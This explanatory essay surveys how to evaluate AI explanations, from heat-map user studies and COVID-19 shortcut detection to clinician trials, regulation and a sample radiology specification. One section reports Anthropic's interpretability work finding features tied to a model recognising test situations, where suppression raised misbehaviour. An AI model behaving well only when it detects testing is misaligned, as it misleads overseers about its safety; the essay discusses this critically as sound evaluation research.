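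The researchers shifted the heat map sideways so that it overlapped the true stretch by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, and randomly assigned each participant to one of these levels. Participants first predicted the AI's class for 20 curves and learned the answer each time, then predicted 20 more without feedback. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Overlap | Participants | Average accuracy | Difference from full overlap (95% interval) | Described the rule correctly |
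|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | – | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 points (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 points (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 points (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

Correctness mattered mostly above 70%. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points between 70% and 55%, where most participants were close to guessing anyway. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the interval includes both no loss and a loss of almost 15 points. The researchers published their hypotheses and sample size in advance. They did not correct for testing five comparisons, but the three significant results would still pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01.

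Individual scores differed widely from the averages. With a fully correct heat map, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the classes, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule. Some of the other 11 may have learned to use the heat map without working out what the AI did, though an abstract pattern is also hard to put into words. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked.

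Ghidini conceded that judging usefulness may take studies with people, and this experiment supports her, because even a perfectly faithful explanation left more than half the participants unable to predict the AI reliably. The experiment doesn't show that the less correct heat maps were worse than none, because every group received one. The AI was also simulated and always followed the true rule, and shifting a heat map sideways is only one way to make it wrong. An overlap of 85% therefore can't be converted into a deletion score, and nobody knows where current methods would fall on this scale.

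### What is an explanation worth to a decision?

People rarely want to predict a model's output for its own sake. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a specific decision. The researcher has to state the possible actions, the unknown fact that their success depends on, and the value of each outcome.

Their example is a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 point if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and waiting is worth 0.5 points either way. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients have a suspicious scan, and 34 of these have the disease, compared with 6 of the other 60. These numbers are invented, as are the doctor's results in the table.

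| Decision-maker | Points per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Ideal, without seeing the scans | 50 |
| Doctor with scans and the model's predictions | 56.5 |
| Doctor with scans, predictions and heat maps | 59.5 |
| Ideal, with the scans | 64 |

Without the scans, the best policy is to wait every time, which gives 50 points. With them, the best policy is to take a biopsy from the 40 suspicious cases, which gives 34 points plus 30 for the patients who wait, or 64 in total. The difference of 14 points is the *theoretic value*, the most that anyone could gain from the scans. A doctor who takes a biopsy from 30 of the suspicious cases and 10 of the others gets 56.5 points on average. An ideal decision-maker who saw only the doctor's choices could do no better than follow them, so an explanation could add at most 7.5 points, the *human-complementary value*. If an experiment shows that heat maps raise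 the doctor's result to 59.5, their *behavioural value* is 3 points, or 40% of the possible 7.5.

The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation method. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has the scan and the prediction gains nothing from the heat map, because the heat map is computed from those two. Explanations can therefore help only people who don't make full use of the information they already have. The proof assumes the decision is about the patient. If the decision is about the model itself, an explanation of its internals may contain information that a single input and output lack.

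Two older experiments show what the framework adds. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and did badly without help. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 10 points (95% interval 7 to 13). In the second, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and none of the explanations reliably helped. Guo and colleagues calculate that these explanations contained almost no information that was missing from the participants' own judgements, so researchers could have predicted the result from a pilot study without explanations.

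The hotel experiment also included heat maps that highlighted random words, in effect a null model. These maps raised accuracy by 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 10, so the real maps may have helped largely for reasons other than their content, perhaps by making people read more carefully. A behavioural value measures the effect of showing an explanation, so it doesn't establish that the explanation was faithful.

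The results also depend heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If waiting were worth 0.9 points instead of 0.5, the best policy would be never to take a biopsy, with or without the scans, and no explanation could have theoretic value. Guo and colleagues suggest analysing a range of values when the right ones are uncertain. This makes the results less dependent on any one choice of values, but it still assumes that a score for the outcome captures everything that matters.

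### Explaining as a conversation

Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019) drew four lessons from social science research on how people explain things to each other. Explanations are *contrastive*, because people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are *selected*, because people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They are *social*, because speakers fit them to what the listener seems to believe. The fourth lesson is that citing causes is more effective than citing probabilities.

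The first lesson fits easily into a statistical account, because the comparison case is part of the estimand. Suppose the patient with a predicted risk of 0.32 asks why it is so high. Compared with the average patient, Shapley values attribute 0.09 to her blood pressure and 0.13 to her age. But if she means "higher than my sister's", and her sister is the same age with average blood pressure and a risk of 0.20, the whole difference of 0.12 is due to blood pressure. A method that always compares with the average may therefore not answer her question. A companion paper, *Explainable AI* (2017), adds that contrastive questions are often easier to answer, because the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases.

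Fitting an explanation to the listener can be formalised, though this is harder. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes *model reconciliation*, in which a robot's explanation is tailored to what the human believes the robot's model to be. In a hospital, this would mean telling a doctor only what she doesn't already expect. Listeners also ask follow-up questions, and *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) concludes that explanation software has to be interactive. Each question may change the estimand, and no metric for a single heat map accounts for this.

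Miller's fourth lesson concerns what to tell the listener, not what the explainer should check, since he also writes that truth and likelihood matter. It is therefore compatible with the demand for error bars. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) separate telling from checking in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, where an explanation consists of a claim that its audience can understand and evidence that an expert can verify. A patient does not need to read the clinical trials to understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing the heart. On this view, a feature attribution is evidence for a claim about the model, and it becomes an explanation only when combined with that claim. The confidence interval is part of the evidence and helps to decide whether to make the claim.

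Bordt and colleagues resist the social view. They consider the resemblance between algorithmic and human explanations superficial, and expect most explanation methods to remain tools for trained users, as p-values are. Such tools are reasonable for a developer debugging a model, but less helpful to a patient or loan applicant who has to live with the decision and lacks that training. Counterfactuals are the only method that Bordt and colleagues single out as readable without it.

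Some reasons for explaining have little to do with better decisions. Several readers offered such reasons in reply to Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, which summarised the decision-theoretic proposal. One pointed out that a radiologist who is responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use a black box, however accurate, if she cannot review its reasoning. Another argued that people subjected to an algorithm's decision deserve respect, which an explanation might help to provide. He imagined an AI counsellor that correctly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. The explanation would then have made her decision worse, as measured by expected regret, even though it told her something she had good reason to want to know.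 Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where the stated decision problem is the wrong one.

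## What do explanations contribute where errors are dangerous?

A doctor who trusts a misleading heat map may treat a patient for the wrong disease, whereas participants in the laboratory studies faced no consequences for misreading one. The evidence from medicine suggests that heat maps can help the people who build and check a diagnostic model, but there is much weaker evidence that they protect the doctors who use it from error.

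### Finding a fault in COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) doubted that the networks had learned to recognise the disease. The positive images in the networks' training sets came from one source and the negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly.

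DeGrave and colleagues trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive images came from scientific articles and websites, and their 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models had the same problem.

The Spanish test showed that something was wrong, and the researchers computed heat maps with Expected Gradients to find out what. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but also highlighted the image edges, the shoulders, and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. These letters differed in style between the two sources.

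They then tested this suspicion by swapping the letters between a positive and a negative image. The swap raised the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the positive image's log odds as much as the letters did ($p = 1/1001$), and only four raised the negative image's log odds more ($p = 5/1001$).

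These p-values concern one pair of images and don't show how often the letters matter across patients. Random patches are also a lenient null model, because most contain nothing as bright and sharp as a letter. Swapping in a neutrally styled letter would have shown whether the networks recognised the source or reacted to any lettering. But the fault was not limited to one training run. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team examined hundreds of models.

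The researchers used the heat maps to decide which experiment to try. Such maps may be most valuable for finding faults that a test in another hospital cannot reveal. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both sets of images. If either feature is related to the diagnosis in both places, a network that uses it will pass the external test without learning anything about the disease.

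Researchers can also look for shortcuts without a heat map. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network separates positive from negative images better than chance, the dataset contains that shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This approach has a clear null hypothesis, but it can only find shortcuts that someone has thought of in advance.

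### Do heat maps show where the disease is?

A letter at the edge of an X-ray is obviously irrelevant, but to judge a map that highlights lung tissue, the viewer has to know whether it is the right tissue. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared seven explanation methods with radiologists at locating ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference, and three others outlined it independently to show how closely experts agree.

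Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its maps overlapped the reference 26.6% less than the second group's outlines did (95% interval 18.1% to 35.0%). The brightest point on its maps fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. But for two findings, Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the reference more than the radiologists' outlines did.

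A model's accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its maps. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the model scored an image with a device higher than one without in about 97% of comparisons, but the brightest point on the map lay on the device in only 36% of cases.

Part of the problem is low resolution. A Grad-CAM map has 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over an image of about 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. If the X-ray shows 40 cm of the body, each cell is almost 3 cm wide, and a lung nodule is by definition no more than 3 cm wide.

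A map can miss the disease because the method misrepresents what the network used or because the network used something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish between these causes. Overlap with the disease and faithfulness to the model are different estimands. A perfectly faithful map of one of the COVID-19 networks, for example, would have highlighted a letter and scored zero for overlap. The researchers' "nightmare scenario" is that someone rejects a sound model because of a bad map. They suggest that maps may be safer to use when the model is confident, but the rank correlation between confidence and overlap was only 0.285, and a model that relies on a shortcut can also be confident.

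Some maps also do worse than a null model. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) kept only the parts of a chest X-ray that a map ranked highest and recorded the model's score as more of the image was restored. A random selection of pixels scored 0.683, compared with 0.594 for Grad-CAM and 0.735 for the best method. The paper advises caution with this metric because it contradicted both a related metric and the researchers' own impression of the maps. That is reasonable, because scattered pixels may preserve the general look of an X-ray better than one compact region does. But the researchers' impression is open to confirmation bias, so it can't establish which metric is wrong.

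### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states and showed them descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray. The participants judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They diagnosed two patients without a model and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the model was deliberately biased. Half the participants, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

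| Help from the model | Change from the 73.0% baseline accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard predictions with explanations | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased predictions with explanations | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The researchers conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the interval is too wide to support that conclusion. Explanations may have recovered almost two thirds of the lost accuracy, or they may have reduced accuracy slightly. The interval does rule out a full recovery.

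The fault was visible in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But almost 67% of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication.

Unlike these clinicians, the researchers who examined the COVID-19 networks suspected a fault from the start, could compare maps from many patients, and could alter an image to see how the model's output changed. A clinician with only one patient's map can't tell whether the model always relies on the bones or did so only this time.

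### Have newer trials changed the picture?

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies published up to November 2025 in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations in medical imaging. They excluded 90 other papers at the last stage of selection because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations. They call the evidence "methodologically fragile". Heat maps and other attributions often improved clinicians' opinion of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, explanations that showed similar cases or used medical concepts were associated with better results.

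A randomised experiment published in April 2026 seems more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. Others received advice from GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023, as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or advice with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who received the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2).

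The second comparison concerns explanations, but its result could have another cause. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 16 of the 20 cases with reasoning and 15 without. That one case would raise the accuracy of radiologists who always followed the advice by five percentage points. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all versions of the advice were equally correct, the reasoning had no significant effect.

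When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4% of the time with reasoning and 30.6% of the time with the plain output. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' suggestion that the reasoning helps doctors notice the model's errors. With the list of five diagnoses, radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion 80% of the time. Whether an explanation was correct made little difference to whether they followed the advice. These percentages come from only a few cases, but they resemble the earlier result with the biased model.

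But following wrong advice isn't always a mistake. If a radiologist would be right in 60% of difficult cases, knows that the model is right in 80%, and can't tell which cases it gets wrong, she does best to follow it every time, even though its advice will be wrong in 20% of these cases. Jessica Hullman objects to research that counts this as overreliance, because such research judges a decision by its outcome and ignores what the person could have known.

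The design of a trial can also make explanations look good. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) used only cases in which the model's advice was correct. In such a trial, anything that persuades people to agree with the model will raise their accuracy, including an explanation with no true content. Comparing real explanations with meaningless ones, as a placebo, can separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of information. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) used such a placebo in ten cases, shuffling the features and their contributions without telling the doctors. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a larger trial could use the same comparison.

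The newer trials therefore do not change the main finding. Some explanations are associated with better decisions, but none of these trials shows that explanations reliably help clinicians catch a model's mistakes.

### Readable models, validation or expert inspection

Computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use inherently interpretable models instead. She wrote that a post hoc explanation can't be entirely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with a model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when. She also disputed that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful features, such as blood test results.

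Part of her argument is supported by a result about Shapley values, which Jessica Hullman describes in a blog post about a talk by Ulrike von Luxburg, who sides with the statisticians on what explanations compute. Ordinary Shapley values give one score per feature. An extended version also scores pairs of features and larger groups, up to size $n$. It reproduces the model exactly if the model contains no interaction among more than $n$ features. One score per feature is enough for an additive model, but people can already read an additive model without an explanation. A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs, and allowing groups of every size gives more than $10^{30}$ scores. The guarantee is therefore most useful for simple models, which least need explaining.

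Rudin's advice is convincing for tabular data when a readable model predicts as well as a black box. It is harder to apply to a CT scan, where a single voxel means nothing by itself. Readability also doesn't make a model correct, as the asthma pattern in the readable pneumonia model showed.

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that current methods cannot reliably explain individual decisions to a doctor or patient, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. Medicine already accepts treatments whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials show that they work. Similarly, *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a 2026 guide for clinicians, lists seven questions to ask before trusting an AI tool, none of which is about explaining a prediction. They include whether researchers studied similar patients, what happens when the model is wrong and who is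 accountable.

Validation has the advantage of a clear estimand, the error rate in a defined population. It is less informative about patients who are rare in that population. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 3,000 patients and finds no serious errors. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 0.1%. But if only 15 of those patients had a lung transplant, the upper limit for transplant patients is

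$$1-0.05^{1/15}\approx 0.18 ,$$

so the model could fail in almost one in five of them. Testing every such group separately isn't feasible, because a population contains more possible subgroups than patients.

Explanations can help engineers decide which groups to test. If heat maps repeatedly highlight surgical clips, an engineer has a reason to collect scans from transplant patients. Ghassemi and her co-authors accept this use, since they recommend explanations for troubleshooting and auditing a model, so the two positions are closer than their slogans make them appear. Klein and colleagues also expect robustness and explanation to coexist. They note that robustness is difficult to verify, and that a doctor can't adequately check a model's prediction or compare its reasoning with her own.

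The clinical evidence suggests that hospitals should use validation results to decide whether to use a model, and should prefer a readable model where it performs as well. Experts should use explanations to find possible faults and then confirm them by experiment. Clinicians should give an explanation of a single prediction little weight in a diagnosis until a trial has shown that such explanations improve diagnoses.

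### What regulators ask for

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, what it can do to help explain its output. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

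Article 86 gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. But this right covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes the triage of emergency patients, while software that reads X-rays normally counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on the list. A patient could therefore have a right under Article 86 to an explanation of her place in the queue, but not of the software's reading of her scan.

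In the United States, explanations matter partly because they can affect whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a piece of software. Some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets a professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, however good its explanations are. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers of AI-enabled devices for evidence of performance, including in relevant subgroups of patients. In principles published in 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts treat a model's logic as one part of transparency, alongside its intended use, performance and limitations.

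In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the explanations that developers and accident investigators need from those needed by people operating the system, such as pilots. The agency asks for information that is understandable, reliable and relevant, with the right amount of detail at the right time. A pilot in an emergency may need a single warning, while an investigator needs recorded data to reconstruct what happened.

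None of these texts sets a maximum error rate for explanations or prescribes a test they must pass. A provider has to state how accurate its model is, but could still supply a heat map with it that nobody has compared with a random one.

The omission matters most when the parties' interests conflict. In the talk that Jessica Hullman describes, von Luxburg distinguished cooperative settings, where both sides want an accurate explanation, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. Different methods can give different answers, each of which may be faithful by some definition, and the bank can present whichever suits it. She concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to an explanation miss this problem. Such a right still has some value because it makes the bank commit to an account that the applicant can challenge. But the applicant can challenge it properly only if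 the bank must also name the method it used and the quantity that method measures.

### Evidence from inside language models

Developers of language models also use explanations to assess safety, because they can't test a model on every request it will receive. In September 2025, Anthropic included evidence from activations in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report on the model's abilities and risks that accompanied its release. A model that behaves well only during tests would seem safer than it is, so the researchers looked for internal features linked to recognising that a situation is artificial. When they suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

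This resembles the study of COVID-19 networks, in that researchers form a hypothesis from an internal pattern and test it with an intervention. It also needs similar controls. A large change to a network's activations can disrupt its behaviour whatever the direction, so the relevant null model is an equally large change in random directions. Error bars should reflect variation across new test scenarios as well as across repeated runs of the same ones.

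Even with these controls, more misbehaviour shows only that the features affect behaviour. The claim that they represent an awareness of being tested depends on how researchers labelled them. Finding no feature for deception would be even weaker evidence, because autoencoders trained with different seeds find partly different features, and a dictionary may lack the relevant one.

### A specification for one radiology tool

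Klein and colleagues accept imperfect methods as long as users know the limits, but they complain that people apply explanations quickly to get an intuition and don't challenge the result. A written specification would make the limits harder to ignore.

Suppose a company sells software that gives each chest CT scan a cancer score $f(x)$ and draws a heat map for scans above a threshold. The company wants its engineers and the hospital's own experts to use the maps to look for shortcuts. It first needs a target for the maps. For any region $R$ of the lungs, let

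$$d(R)=f(x)-f(x_{R\to\text{healthy}})$$

be the drop in the score when software replaces that region with realistic healthy tissue. The company measures the drop for the highlighted region and for 99 random regions of the same size and shape. The map fails if five or more of the random regions cause at least as large a drop, which corresponds to a p-value above 0.05. The estimand is the share of flagged scans on which the map fails.

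The company then measures this share in five hospitals that supplied no training data. All the numbers here are invented.

| Entry | What the company states |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Suggesting possible shortcuts for experts to test |
| Target | Whether the highlighted region affects the score more than random regions do |
| Population | Adults referred for a chest CT scan whom the model flags |
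| Assumptions | The replacement tissue looks normal to the model, and no other region carries the same evidence |
| Failure rate | 48 of 400 scans, or 12% |
| Null comparison | Maps borrowed from other patients fail on 93% of scans |
| Location | The brightest point lies inside the tumour in 210 of 300 confirmed cancers, or 70% (95% interval 65% to 75%) |
| Detection of planted shortcuts | 17 of 20 found (62% to 97%), with 2 false alarms in 20 sound models (1% to 32%) |
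| Excluded uses | Confirming or overruling a diagnosis, measuring a tumour, choosing where to take a biopsy, explaining a decision to a patient |
| Validity | Ends when the company retrains the model or a hospital introduces a new type of scanner |

For more scans from the same five hospitals, the 95% interval for the maps' failure rate runs from about 9% to 15%. But out of 80 scans per hospital, the maps failed on 3, 5, 8, 12 and 20, which is more variation than chance would normally produce. Treating the five hospitals as a sample of all similar ones widens the interval to between 2% and 22%. A buyer at another hospital needs this wider interval, but it is for the average hospital's failure rate, and the rate at the buyer's own hospital could fall outside it.

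What a failed test means depends on the assumptions. If a patient has two tumours and either is enough for a high score, replacing one doesn't change the score. The map then fails the test even if it correctly highlights a tumour that the model uses, just as switching off $A$ had no effect while $B$ carried the same signal.

To measure how well the maps reveal faults, the company trains 40 copies of the model. In 20 of the training sets it adds a small artificial mark to the scans with cancer and checks that the resulting models rely on it. Engineers who don't know which copies are faulty look at 50 maps from each and decide. These rates show why a suspicion still needs an experiment. If one in ten models in practice has such a shortcut, the probability that a suspected model really has one is

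$$\frac{0.85\times 0.1}{0.85\times 0.1+0.10\times 0.9}\approx 0.49 .$$

About half of the alarms would be false. This is acceptable for an engineer, who can remove the suspicious feature from some scans and see whether the scores change, but such an alarm would be a poor basis for a radiologist to dismiss a warning of cancer. A natural shortcut may also be less conspicuous than an artificial mark, so the detection rate probably overstates how well the method works.

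If the company wanted radiologists to use the maps for diagnosis, it would have to add the result of a trial in which some of the model's predictions were wrong and some participants received placebo maps. The trial would also need to be large. With 457 clinicians, Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of explanations to within about five points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to two points with the same design would take roughly 2,800.
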